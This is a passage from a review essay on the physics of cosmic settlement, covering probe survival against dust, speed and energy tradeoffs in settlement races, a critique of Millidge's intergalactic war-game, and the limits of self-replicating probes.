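At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive no more than this, so they launch spares to make up for losses. If there are ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, a probe with frontal area A that travels a distance d survives with probability exp(−dAρ), so exp(dAρ) probes must be launched for one to survive on average. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40.

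This calculation uses a frontal area of one square centimetre. Five kilograms of iron with that cross-section would make a rod six metres long, which is conceivable. The slower designs need only two probes per galaxy if they are equally narrow, but 35 tonnes of uranium would then make a rod 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would need armour, which Armstrong and Sandberg do not work out for these designs.

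Dust is the other weak point they name, and they warn that ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group. Their formula gives a milder result. With ten times the dust, the same 31 probes would be enough for a tenth of the distance, which is still more than a billion light-years. Dust is much thicker within the Milky Way, and they concede that probes may not be able to leave directly from the Sun. Staging posts several thousand light-years away would solve this with little loss on a cosmic scale. These posts would be the first places for factions racing each other from Earth to fight over.

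Sandberg sets a probe's speed limit at the point where the energy of a dust grain hitting it exceeds the energy of all the probe's chemical bonds. A 5-kilogram probe as strong as diamond could survive a 2.5-microgram grain up to about 91 per cent of light speed, and a one-tonne probe could go much faster. Ordinary interstellar gas also heats the probe, delivering 46 kilowatts per square metre at 87 per cent of light speed, more than thirty times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, and a thin rod at about 99.995 per cent. Better shielding might raise these limits, but any probe made of ordinary matter has a speed beyond which extra energy is useless.

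### What a little more speed is worth

The table shows a flight of 10 million light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion. Energy is in multiples of the probe's rest energy, mc², before any losses in the launcher:

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Flight time (million years) | Kinetic energy | Years saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.11 | 1.29 | |
| 0.99 | 10.10 | 6.09 | 1,010,000 |
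| 0.999 | 10.01 | 21.4 | 91,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10.001 | 69.7 | 9,000 |

Each nine added to a ship's speed, as a fraction of light speed, takes about three times as much additional energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as many years. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed gets a lone settler to the target galaxy 91,000 years earlier. Since a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, that gains the settler about a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's light. The settler should never use more than that share of the galaxy's energy on this step, or more than a millionth on the next.

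Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord puts the radius of the affectable universe at 16.5 billion light-years in today's distances, and light that leaves a year later gets one light-year less far. Each year of delay therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume, or three to four of the 20 billion galaxies he counts. A delay of 91,000 years loses about a 60,000th of the volume, so a lone settler would lose little by spending centuries planning.

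On the longest trips even a lone settler has a good reason to go fast, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, a probe launched at half of light speed gets no farther than 4 billion light-years, one at 80 per cent gets 7.6 billion, and one at 99 per cent gets 13.3 billion. Going from 80 to 99 per cent multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by more than five, while going from 99 per cent to light speed would increase it by only about half. Sandberg reports that stopping to refuel also extends a probe's range. A probe that travels at half of light speed and returns to that speed every billion years reaches 7.5 billion light-years, nearly as far as a single launch at 80 per cent.

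### Dividing a budget between probes and speed

Sandberg's *Space races* asks how a settler with a fixed budget should divide it. The settler has a mass R, turns a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and the probes need (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the factor from the formula for kinetic energy. Setting the two equal gives

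γ = 1/f, so v = c√(1 − f²).

If half of the mass becomes probes, they fly at 87 per cent of light speed. If only a tenth does, they fly at 99.5 per cent, but there are a fifth as many.

Next, Sandberg spreads the targets evenly through a sphere and minimizes the time until the last probe lands. All the probes should then arrive together, because energy used to get a nearby probe there early would be better used on a distant one. Each probe's speed is therefore proportional to the distance it travels, and approaches light speed at the edge of the sphere. Sandberg concludes that the settler should turn about 27 per cent of the energy budget into probes, which makes the average γ 3.7. But his integral gives an average γ of 3π/4, or 2.36, so the share turned into probes should be 4/(3π), about 42 per cent. On either figure, most of the budget goes to accelerating the probes.

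This need not burn much of the cosmic commons. One solar system's mass, divided this way, would send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars that Sandberg takes to be within reach. At 5 kilograms a star, a millionth of a solar system would be enough. Settlers who want more speed can harvest a few nearby systems first, and the width of the region they must harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy. Going from 87 per cent of light speed to the most extreme speed he considers, where even the faint microwave background left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard, makes that region only about 460 times wider.

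Sandberg therefore finds no support for the idea that fast settlement must waste a significant share of the universe. He allows two exceptions. Settlers may need enormous numbers of spare probes to get through thick dust, and rivals already travelling at the top speed may launch extra probes to improve their chances of winning.

### Two settlers and one galaxy

Speed is worth far more when there is a rival. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, arriving one year ahead is worth the whole galaxy, whereas a lone settler would gain only a ten-billionth of it by arriving a year sooner. On the flight of 10 million light-years, a probe at 99.9 per cent of light speed needs only about 0.005 per cent more energy to arrive a year earlier. The rival can also speed up, and each small increase is worthwhile on its own, so neither has a reason to stop until they reach a physical limit. *Implications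 of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) accordingly assumes that all ambitious civilizations expand at about the same speed, the highest that is practical.

In a race from one home star, the weaker side can give up most targets and concentrate its energy on a few fast probes. The stronger side can match any launch it sees coming, so Sandberg expects secrecy and unpredictability to matter. Once both sides have reached the speed limit, the outcome of the race depends on small delays and on whose probe breaks down. Launching probes that will probably fail may then be worthwhile.

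Launching first may be a mistake if technology is still improving. Over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one billionth of light speed is worth waiting a year for. Sandberg also shows how a poorer group can arrive before a richer one. The richer group sends a probe 200 light-years at 83 per cent of light speed, and it arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 per cent, so a direct trip would take it about 360 years. If it first takes over nearby stars and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than seven years yields too few resources, and gathering for more than forty gives the richer group too long a lead. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

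Between neighbouring stars, building speed matters more than top speed. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) follows Hanson in calculating the speed of a settlement front from the time spent at stops as well as in flight. With the Sprinters' hops of 20 light-years and stops of 50 years, raising the probes' speed from 0.9 to 0.999 of light speed increases the front's speed from 0.277 to 0.286, which is less than the gain from cutting the stops to 45 years.

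How much would rivals burn in the end? A simple contest model gives an alarming answer. Two factions each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each one's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If one spends a and the other b, the first ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A side that spends a against a rival's b gains by spending more until b/(a + b)² falls to 1. Both sides face the same choice, so a and b both settle at 0.25. Each uses up half of what it owns and ends with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have ended with a whole galaxy.

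The model assumes that using more resources always improves the odds. This is false for speed once probes reach the limit set by dust and heat. It may be true for the number of probes, as in Sandberg's lottery. The assumption would be more plausible if rival fleets had to fight for a system on arrival, because settlers could then use any amount of material on escorts and weapons.

Time also limits how much energy rivals can use. If a rival launches at once at 99.9 per cent of light speed towards the galaxy 10 million light-years away, a light signal sent at the same moment would arrive only about 10,000 years sooner. A faction that spent longer than that collecting energy, whether for speed, spares or escorts, would therefore lose the race. The Sun gives off about a millionth of its lifetime light in 10,000 years, so rivals who live on starlight would use only about a millionth of each star's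 light before launching towards their next target.

The limit fails if settlers can turn matter into energy quickly. Sandberg's model assumes that they can, and Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* suggests feeding matter to microscopic black holes, which would release its energy as radiation. Olson admits that nobody has worked out the practical limits of this. If it is possible, a faction could burn most of a star in the time it takes to prepare a launch, and the contest model becomes much more worrying. This seems to be the most important open question in the physics of waste, and neither Hanson nor Sandberg answers it in their papers.

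When the competitors are aliens, Sandberg suggests aiming for the distance at which two expanding civilizations would typically meet. Nearer galaxies are few and probably unclaimed, and aliens will probably have claimed those much farther away by the time a probe arrives. If civilizations are rare enough, that distance lies beyond the horizon and settlers don't need to hurry to beat aliens.

### Gathering fuel on the way

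Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing during the flight. In another scheme, probes collect gas on the way, copy themselves and spread out, so that they reach a whole galaxy at once. Suppose an inert probe leaves for a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, and 10,000 years later a rival launches self-copying probes at the same speed. The inert probe lands first, but its descendants can travel at most 10,000 light-years before the swarm arrives. If it lands at the centre, they can reach about 4 per cent of the galaxy's disc in that time, and the rival takes most of the rest.

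Gathering fuel in flight is difficult. Over 10 million light-years, a probe would meet only about 40 milligrams of gas for each square metre of scoop, so it would need a scoop about 400 metres wide to collect 5 kilograms. It would also have to bring the gas up to its own speed, which takes energy and slows the probe. Stars and gas clouds are richer sources, but they lie off the direct route, and a route one per cent longer cancels the advantage of flying at 99.9 per cent of light speed instead of 99 per cent.

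If the scheme works, it would deplete the commons. The leading probes would use up matter in their path and throw the remains backwards, where later travellers would find them harder to use. Many generations would also be born in flight, so Hanson's selection for settlers who care only about speed would apply again.

Olson's models include probes of this kind, but most of the burning happens after the probes have passed. In his models, settlers convert between 1 and 5 per cent of the universe's matter into radiation to power their activities. Dark matter is probably out of their reach, so this would be roughly 6 to 30 per cent of all ordinary matter. Olson calls his figures for how much matter life would consume, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses".

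Such consumption could be wasteful partly because it happens too early. A computer can do more with each joule in a colder universe, and Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early could reduce what they eventually achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. On this view, settlers could race across the universe using little energy and still lose almost all of that potential if fear of rivals made them use their stars at once. Sandberg therefore wants good rules for settlement in place before the settlers lose contact with one another.

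## Paper war-games of attack and defence between stars and galaxies

Hanson and Sandberg both assume, without calculating it, that settlers can hold a star system once they have landed. Other writers have tried to check this assumption with paper war-games, in which they give a determined attacker weapons that known physics allows and work out what a prepared defender could do.

In an early dispute, several writers had claimed that war between stars would be too expensive to wage. Robert Freitas (1979) answered them in *Xenology*, a book-length scientific survey of alien life, with the example of a 190,000-tonne warship sent to attack an enemy 100 light-years away. The ship accelerates and later brakes at the strength of Earth's gravity, so the trip takes nine years on board. Freitas puts the energy needed at 9 × 10²⁶ joules, which the Sun gives off in about two and a half seconds. On arrival,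 the ship melts the top ten metres of a thousandth of the planet's surface, which he thinks would destroy every major population centre. That takes another 10²² joules, the equivalent of 120 tonnes of antimatter.

A year later Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, gave a figure about twice as high for the same trip, perhaps because he now also counted braking. He calculated that launching the ship would take a star-scale civilization as much effort as launching four Saturn V Moon rockets takes humanity.

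Both figures leave out fuel. The ship would reach 99.98 per cent of light speed, and stopping it with the fusion engine that Sandberg assumes would take about three times the Earth's mass in fuel. The argument holds if the ship travels more slowly. At half of light speed, the same engine would need only about 100 times the ship's mass in fuel to stop, and a launcher at home could get the ship and its fuel moving with less than a second of the Sun's output, though the voyage would last 200 years.

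The energy required is therefore a poor argument against interstellar war, at least for anyone who controls a star. But the planet in Freitas's scenario does not fight back, and the attacker gains nothing from melting its cities beyond eliminating an enemy. An attacker who wants only that does not need a warship, because 86 tonnes of any material moving at 90 per cent of light speed carries the same 10²² joules.

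Freitas also considered how an interstellar state might defend itself. On Earth a compact country is easier to defend than a straggling one, which suggests that an empire in space should be a sphere. But most of the sphere would be empty, and two states could occupy the same region if one wanted planets like Jupiter and the other wanted planets like Earth. With no real border to hold, each system would have to defend itself. Some writers had suggested a command network with no capital, so that a single attack couldn't destroy the government. Freitas noted that such a network would communicate slowly and duplicate a lot of work.

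### Millidge's war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published a much fuller war-game, which Rob Wiblin retold in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, a civilization that controls the Milky Way defends itself against one that controls Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. The two are roughly equal in stars, mass and energy. Each has had time to invent everything worth inventing, and neither can travel faster than light or break any other known physical law. Millidge says he is not a physicist and may be wrong about particular points. He leaves out diplomacy, spying and hacking, though he expects hacking to favour the defender because modern cryptography does.

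He concludes that the war strongly favours a defender that is as capable as the attacker and has prepared for an attack. An unprepared defender could lose most of what it has built without warning. The difference depends on how lasers, relativistic projectiles and invasion fleets work.

### Lasers

A Dyson swarm could feed its star's power into lasers, and swarms around many stars could fire at the same target. Millidge supposes that together they could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, roughly a hundredth of the power that Freitas attributes to a galaxy-scale civilization. Space between galaxies is so empty that almost all of the light would arrive. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a millisecond. (Millidge and Wiblin both mistakenly give a time in microseconds.) The same lasers could carry power between stars in peacetime, so building them would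 not reveal a planned attack, and the target would see nothing until the beam struck.

Light spreads out as it travels, however. If a laser array of width D sends out light of wavelength λ, the beam at distance L covers a spot of radius

r = 1.22 λL/D.

Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 kilometres in radius at the distance of Andromeda takes an array about 0.6 astronomical units (AU) wide, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge supposes arrays thousands of kilometres wide, which is thousands of times too small. This conflicts with his own calculation that a telescope, which is subject to the same law, would have to be about 100 AU across to see one-kilometre details in Andromeda.

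In *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critic noticed the error but seems to have overcorrected it. The critic asks for an array between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ metres wide, which would focus the beam to a spot between 30 and 300 metres in radius. That might suit an attack on a single small habitat, but it is a thousand times finer than Millidge needs. The critic also gets some physics wrong, such as the claim that a projectile can arrive "years before its own light signature", which would require it to outrun light. Several of the other objections are still worth checking.

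The error about width matters little when the target is a planet. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would spread the beam over a spot about 6 million kilometres in radius, and nearly all of the light would miss. But the beam carries 10³⁵ watts, so the part that hit would still deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart within about half an hour.

The critic also objects that stars scattered across a galaxy could not act as one laser array during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. But each swarm could work as a separate array and fire at a time that everyone had agreed on thousands of years earlier, since the beams would only need to land in the same place.

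### Moving out of the way

Aiming is a much bigger problem. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict where a target will be 5 million years after the moment it observes. Stars and planets move predictably enough for this, but a habitat with an engine can change course unpredictably.

The same problem exists between neighbouring stars, on a smaller scale. At a distance of 10 light-years, 20 years pass between the light leaving a target and the beam reaching it. If the target has changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walk, it will be about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, or more than 2,000 times the beam spot's 300-kilometre radius. This is why settlers value jitter. With Sandberg's fusion engine, a habitat could change its speed by one kilometre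 per second by expelling less than one 30,000th of its mass. To change the Earth's speed by one metre per second, the same engine would have to expel about 170 trillion tonnes, so planets cannot dodge in practice.

An attacker who has lost track of a target can still sweep the beam over every place where it might be. It takes about 10 million joules to vaporize a kilogram of rock or metal, so a habitat whose walls weigh a tonne per square metre is destroyed by about 10¹⁰ joules per square metre. The time needed to sweep a disc of radius r is

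t = πr²E/P,

where E is the energy needed per square metre and P is the power of the beam. The table uses this formula for two attackers. The star-scale attacker turns a third of a Sun-like star's light into a beam, and the galaxy-scale attacker has Millidge's 10³⁵ watts.

| What the attacker sweeps | Attacker | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar collectors of 1 kg per square metre, within 1 AU of one star | Star-scale | 1.5 hours |
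| Habitats with walls of 1 tonne per square metre, within 100 AU of one star | Star-scale | 1,750 years |
| The same habitats, within 100 AU of every star in the Milky Way | Galaxy-scale | 560,000 years |
| The same habitats, scattered through the whole Milky Way | Galaxy-scale | 1.7 billion years |

These rough figures ignore mirrors and shields, and the chance that a habitat moves back into an area the beam has already covered. But they support Millidge's main advice, which is to move away from the stars. He suggests that a cautious civilization should lift the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years and a course that changes at random. Attacking such a civilization, he writes, would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Scattering the habitats through the galaxy makes the sweep about 3,000 times longer than keeping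 them near stars.

The first row illustrates the most serious objection to this advice, which is that the most efficient structures may also be the most vulnerable. Thin collectors could steer well using the pressure of sunlight, although people sometimes say that huge structures cannot dodge. But the collectors have to stay close to their star to be useful, and an attacker with a similar star can sweep the whole area around it within hours. A civilization that wants to be safe from beams therefore has to give up the Dyson swarm, or treat it as expendable and have other sources of power to fight on with.

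Dispersal has other disadvantages. Millidge notes that the fastest and most powerful minds would have to be dense, because their parts need to exchange signals quickly, and a dense mind is an obvious target. If a civilization spread its habitats out to 100 AU, a message would take about 28 hours to cross from one side to the other. The civilization would also still be visible because, as the critic points out, scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as crowded ones. An attacker in Andromeda would learn from this heat only that somebody lives in the Milky Way, but a neighbour 10 light-years away might track warm habitats one by one.

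That neighbour could see where each habitat was 20 years earlier, so it would need to search only the area the habitat could have moved into, not the whole system. If we ignore the star's gravity, a habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second would be safe for about 100 seconds of a star-scale attacker's full fire. A change of one kilometre per second would protect it for about three years. Jitter therefore works between neighbouring stars, but only if the changes in speed are large enough.

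Millidge also suggests hiding the most important equipment behind the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, so that the black hole blocks a beam from a known direction. The critic correctly replies that a black hole bends passing light inwards and focuses it behind itself. This leaves at most a small sheltered region close to the black hole, and Millidge had already conceded that such regions would not be large.

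### Relativistic projectiles

Unlike a beam, a projectile can correct its aim. Millidge imagines attackers launching projectiles at a region of the enemy galaxy and letting them choose targets with their own sensors during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of the flight. A small sideways thrust at that stage is enough to reach a particular habitat. Close to the target, each projectile could break into many smaller ones. Millidge thinks an attacker would need projectiles against habitats that keep moving.

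The disadvantage is that light gets there first. If the defender sees the launch, or sees the projectile pass a sensor, the warning time is

(distance/c) × (1/β − 1),

where β is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed.

| Where the defender first sees it | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | At 0.99 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour away | 400 seconds | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
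| 10 light-years away | 1.1 years | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| 2.5 million light-years away | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

A sensor one light-hour from the Sun, somewhat beyond Jupiter's orbit, gives the planets less than seven minutes' warning of the slowest projectile in the table. Seeing the launch gives far more time, but a launch may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary industry of a star-scale or galaxy-scale civilization. The attacker can also keep the projectile cold and dark by sending its waste heat in a narrow beam away from the target. Millidge thinks the defender would still have the advantage between galaxies, because a large object moving that fast would not look natural and would become detectable when it hit the thicker gas and dust around the target galaxy. He expects defenders to place sensors hundreds of thousands of light-years out and perhaps to scatter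 dust on the likely approaches. He does not claim that they would always see a projectile in time.

Once defenders have seen a projectile, they only need to push it off course. The push has to be too strong for the projectile's own engine to undo, but it can be small if it comes early. At 0.9 of light speed, a projectile takes about 4,000 seconds to cover the last light-hour. A sideways push of 12 centimetres per second at the start of that distance makes it miss a habitat one kilometre wide. To make it miss the Earth, the push has to be about 1.6 kilometres per second, or 18 centimetres per second if it comes a light-year away.

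Defenders could push a projectile off course with the lasers on their Dyson swarms, which would boil off part of its surface and might also blind its sensors. The critic estimates that changing the speed of a million-tonne projectile by 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules, and argues from this that deflection takes more than a nudge. The estimate looks much too high. Even if it is right, the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules at 0.9 of light speed, so the defender would use about a millionth of the energy the attacker did.

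The harder task is to hit the projectile early enough. Defenders at the target see it where it was when the light left it, and by the time that light arrives, the projectile is close behind. If they fire as soon as they see it, the beam meets it at (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the distance at which they saw it. At 0.9 of light speed this fraction is one nineteenth, so they must see the projectile 19 light-hours away to hit it one light-hour away. At 0.99 of light speed, hitting it at the same distance requires seeing it 199 light-hours away, about 50 times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Extra speed therefore helps an attacker much more than it helps a settler without rivals. Defenders can gain some time by placing lasers as well as sensors far from the target.

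Attackers might also send more projectiles than the defence can handle. Energy would not stop them, since ten million one-kilogram projectiles at 0.9 of light speed have as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in about three thousandths of a second. Each would strike with the energy of 28 million tonnes of TNT. Millidge thinks that lasers on a Dyson swarm could plausibly deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At a thousand per second, 400 seconds of warning would let the defence deal with only 400,000 of the ten million. Earlier warning or more lasers would change the result. The outcome depends on how many projectiles arrive at once and how many the defence can deal with. The defender's advantage in energy per shot, which is central to Wiblin's account, matters less when both sides have a whole star to draw on.

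Dust could be a better defence against a swarm than lasers. A milligram grain hits a projectile moving at 0.9 of light speed with the energy of about 28 tonnes of TNT, enough to shatter a small projectile. A shell of such grains at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with one grain for every 100 square centimetres, would need about a twelve-thousandth of Mercury's mass. The fragments would keep their speed and most of their energy, so the shell would have to be far enough from its target's path's end for the fragments to spread out and mostly miss what it protects. Attackers could use long, thin projectiles, which are less likely to hit a grain.

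### Invasion fleets

To take a civilization's territory as well as destroy it, an attacker has to send ships that stop when they arrive, and Millidge thinks this makes invasion fleets the weakest of the three weapons. The ships have to carry their braking fuel, and their exhaust points towards the defender while they brake. Millidge expects the braking of a large fleet to last thousands of years and to be impossible to miss. If Freitas's warship used a fusion engine to brake from half of light speed over two years, the engine would put out about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly the power of the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth.

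Wiblin understates the difficulty of stopping when he says that equipment for slowing down adds "basically the same amount again" to what a fleet needs for speeding up. The ratios of starting mass to final mass for the two stages multiply, so if each is 100, a ship that does both with its own engine starts at 10,000 times its final mass. A launcher at home removes only the factor of 100 for speeding up.

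The critic objects that sails could brake a fleet without fuel. Magnetic sails could do this, and so could light sails where there is enough light. But the objection weakens the argument about fuel more than the argument about secrecy because, as Millidge notes, a magnetic sail heats the gas it drags against, so it would glow in all directions.

In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) consider a civilization whose people live on ships travelling so close to light speed that time aboard runs 10,000 times slower than on the planets they pass. They show that passengers could cross the Milky Way within a human lifetime, but add that such ships would be easy to destroy. A single gram of matter in the way would strike with the energy of more than 200 million tonnes of TNT. Enemies of an invasion fleet at this speed would also have 10,000 years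 to prepare for every year that passed on board.

A fleet that survived all this would arrive in small numbers against defenders who had their industry around them and had perhaps been watching it approach for thousands of years. It would have to build factories from whatever the defenders had left unused. Millidge therefore expects an invasion to come last, after bombardment has broken the defenders' sensors and lasers, and to consist of small self-replicating probes that look for somewhere quiet to multiply.

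### Whether the war would pay

The attacker would map the enemy galaxy for millions of years before launching its projectiles. If they flew at 90% of light speed, it would fire its lasers about 278,000 years later so that everything arrived together. It would first hit the swarms, the planets and the sensors. It would then have to keep firing blindly, because it would not see what its lasers had done until 5 million years after firing them.

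A defender that had hidden spare factories, kept them cold and scattered its habitats would probably survive. It could also fire back, though whether the threat of retaliation would deter an attack is a question for game theory. An attacker would also lose more resources than it gained. Wiblin gives the example of a mind that wants only paperclips, which would end up with more of them by turning its own galaxy into paperclips and guarding them than by using up part of that galaxy to seize the ruins of another. Millidge expects each galaxy to end up with whoever settled it first, with wars mostly limited to the early period when rival settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time.

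He allows two exceptions. An attacker might hate the defender enough to spend more resources on the war than it could gain. Or the defender might be a young civilization that still has everything around stars and planets. Humanity is an extreme example of the second, since everyone lives on or near one planet whose orbit anyone could calculate.

Millidge's war-game assumes two equal sides, which limits what it can show. The anonymous critic goes too far in calling the whole result circular for this reason, since equal sides can still be in an offence-dominant situation, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of cheap drones shows. If the attacker has a galaxy and the defender has one star, the attacker can sweep everything within 100 AU of that star in 70 seconds, while a star-scale attacker would need 1,750 years. Some of the defender's habitats might be farther out, and the defender might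 already have sent ships away. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between star systems, assumes that no attack can be certain of complete success, and gives self-contained habitats in the outer parts of a system as an example of what might escape. The survivors would still have lost the system.

An attacker could gain such a lead by starting earlier. A civilization that began a few million years before its neighbour could hold a galaxy while the neighbour was still building its first swarm. Aliens from different galaxies would be very unlikely to start at the same time. Factions from Earth would start at about the same time, but small differences between them could still grow quickly while their industries were doubling every few years.

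### Neighbouring stars

A war between two galaxies is a bad guide to conflict between rivals from Earth, whose first territories outside the solar system would be a few light-years apart. Millidge himself thinks that attack and defence would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions in the same galaxy, and that a defender who follows his advice would have only a small advantage. Readers who met the argument elsewhere may have missed this limit. Wiblin explains that the defender's advantage grows with distance but does not discuss neighbouring stars, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, consists mostly of Millidge's two paragraphs on invasion ships.

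Calculations support this caveat. Reducing the distance from 2.5 million light-years to 10 cuts the width of the laser array needed for a 300-kilometre spot from 0.6 AU to about 400 kilometres. The delay the attacker must allow for when aiming falls from 5 million years to 20. A defender's maximum warning of a projectile travelling at 0.99 of light speed falls from 25,000 years to 37 days. Over the shorter distance, projectiles also fly through a region full of dust, stars and other traffic, where an unusual object is harder to notice.

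Very little of this helps an invader. A fleet still has to brake in plain sight and fight defenders who can draw on a star's power. Between neighbouring stars, it may therefore be fairly easy to destroy what a rival has built but very hard to capture it. Hanson raised the same possibility in 2008. The possibility is awkward for the economic models, in which settlers can stop racing once they have landed because nobody gains by attacking them. A rival that fears its neighbour, or wants the neighbour's future share of the stars, may gain enough just by destroying what the neighbour has built.

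New settlements would be especially exposed to attack. Suppose settlers begin a Dyson swarm on Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule, 10 light-years from a hostile neighbour that already has one. Light from the start of the work reaches the neighbour after 10 years, and a projectile launched then at 0.9 of light speed takes another 11 to arrive. It would hit in year 21, when the new swarm was less than a thousandth of its final size and could power hardly any defence. If the two had arrived at about the same time, neither would yet have the power to launch such an attack, but a head start of a few decades would be enough.

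## Self-replicating attackers and weapons that could destroy a galaxy

In Millidge's war-game, the attacker has to build everything it throws at the enemy, so the outcome depends on each side's resources. If a weapon could multiply after its release, a small group could start it, and its reach would depend on how well it spread rather than on the group's resources. Writers have worried about self-replicating probes and about a few speculative physical processes that, if they are possible, could spread through matter or through space itself. Most of the evidence about probes comes from simulations, while the evidence about the physical processes is mostly personal estimates of probability.

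### Whether probes would run out of control

The dispute about runaway probes grew out of the question of whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization needs to build only one self-replicating probe, whose copies could then reach every star in the Milky Way in far less time than the galaxy has existed. The astronomer Michael Hart had already estimated that ships flying at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Tipler's point that nothing would stop the probes' spread once it had started. Since nobody had seen such a probe, Tipler concluded that there were no other civilizations.

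Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilizations would refuse to build such machines. Copying errors would pass from one generation of probes to the next, with unforeseeable consequences. In the worst case, the machines might convert a whole species and its technology into more probes. Forgan (2019) objects in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that this argument treats each civilization as if it had a single will. Once the technology is good enough, a handful of people could build a probe illegally.

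Sagan and Newman feared an accident, but the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, also in 1983, considered "deadly probes" built deliberately to find and destroy young technological civilizations. In 2015, the novelist Charlie Stross described a similar weapon, a single probe whose descendants build powerful lasers around many stars and fire at any planet that shows signs of technology. Such a weapon could leave a galaxy without interplanetary civilizations for as long as its stars shine, which would free its builder from rivals but gain it no territory.

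### Copying errors

The errors that worried Sagan and Newman might also stop the probes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a probe to a living cell. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, contain proteins made by earlier ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Kowald thinks a probe's machine tools would face the same problem even if its software stayed perfect, so comparing copies of the instructions, which protects a probe's aims, would not help.

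In his toy model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S(n) = qⁿ of its original quality, and building the next one takes

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d),

where S_d is the quality at which copying fails altogether. Kowald supposes that each copy loses 5 per cent of its quality (q = 0.95), that copying fails at 10 per cent, and that the first copy takes 500 years, which makes k equal to 425. By the fortieth generation a copy takes about 15,000 years. With stars five light-years apart and probes flying at one per cent of light speed, the spread slows down from the start and never gets past 225 light-years.

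That distance would give a rival little protection, because a sphere of that radius around the Sun holds roughly 200,000 stars. The limit also depends heavily on how far a probe flies between stops and how much quality it loses per copy. To cross the Milky Way in hops of five light-years, a probe would need 20,000 generations, so it could lose no more than about one part in 9,000 of its quality per copy. If it flew 2,500 light-years between stops, it could cross in 40 generations even with Kowald's 5 per cent loss.

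Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that copies itself accurately enough to avoid the collapse. He argues that they would have no reason to, because mortal designers care most about nearby stars and quick results, and cruder probes copy themselves faster. This may be true of explorers with a limited budget, but it is much less convincing for an AI system that does not age, or for anyone who wants a weapon to reach the whole galaxy.

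A more basic doubt is whether anyone can build a self-copying probe at all. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone has worked out a complete step-by-step process for turning raw asteroid material into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth. Electrical insulation and the packaging of computer chips may be harder still. If a probe has to carry the parts it cannot make, or the equipment to make them, it may become too heavy to launch. Its materials would also have to survive 10,000 years or more in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will solve all these problems for their 30-gram replicator, which they compare with an acorn, although an acorn grows in soil and air on a planet that already has life.

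### Probes that hunt other probes

Another proposal holds that some probes would mutate into predators and keep the rest in check. A probe is a convenient source of refined material, so dismantling one may take less energy than mining an asteroid. Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes around a star and P the number of predators. Leaving out traffic between stars,

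dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R RP
dP/dt = b_P RP − d_P P.

Ordinary probes multiply at the rate b_R until they approach K, the largest number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at a rate set by d_R. Predators multiply by consuming ordinary probes and die off at the rate d_P.

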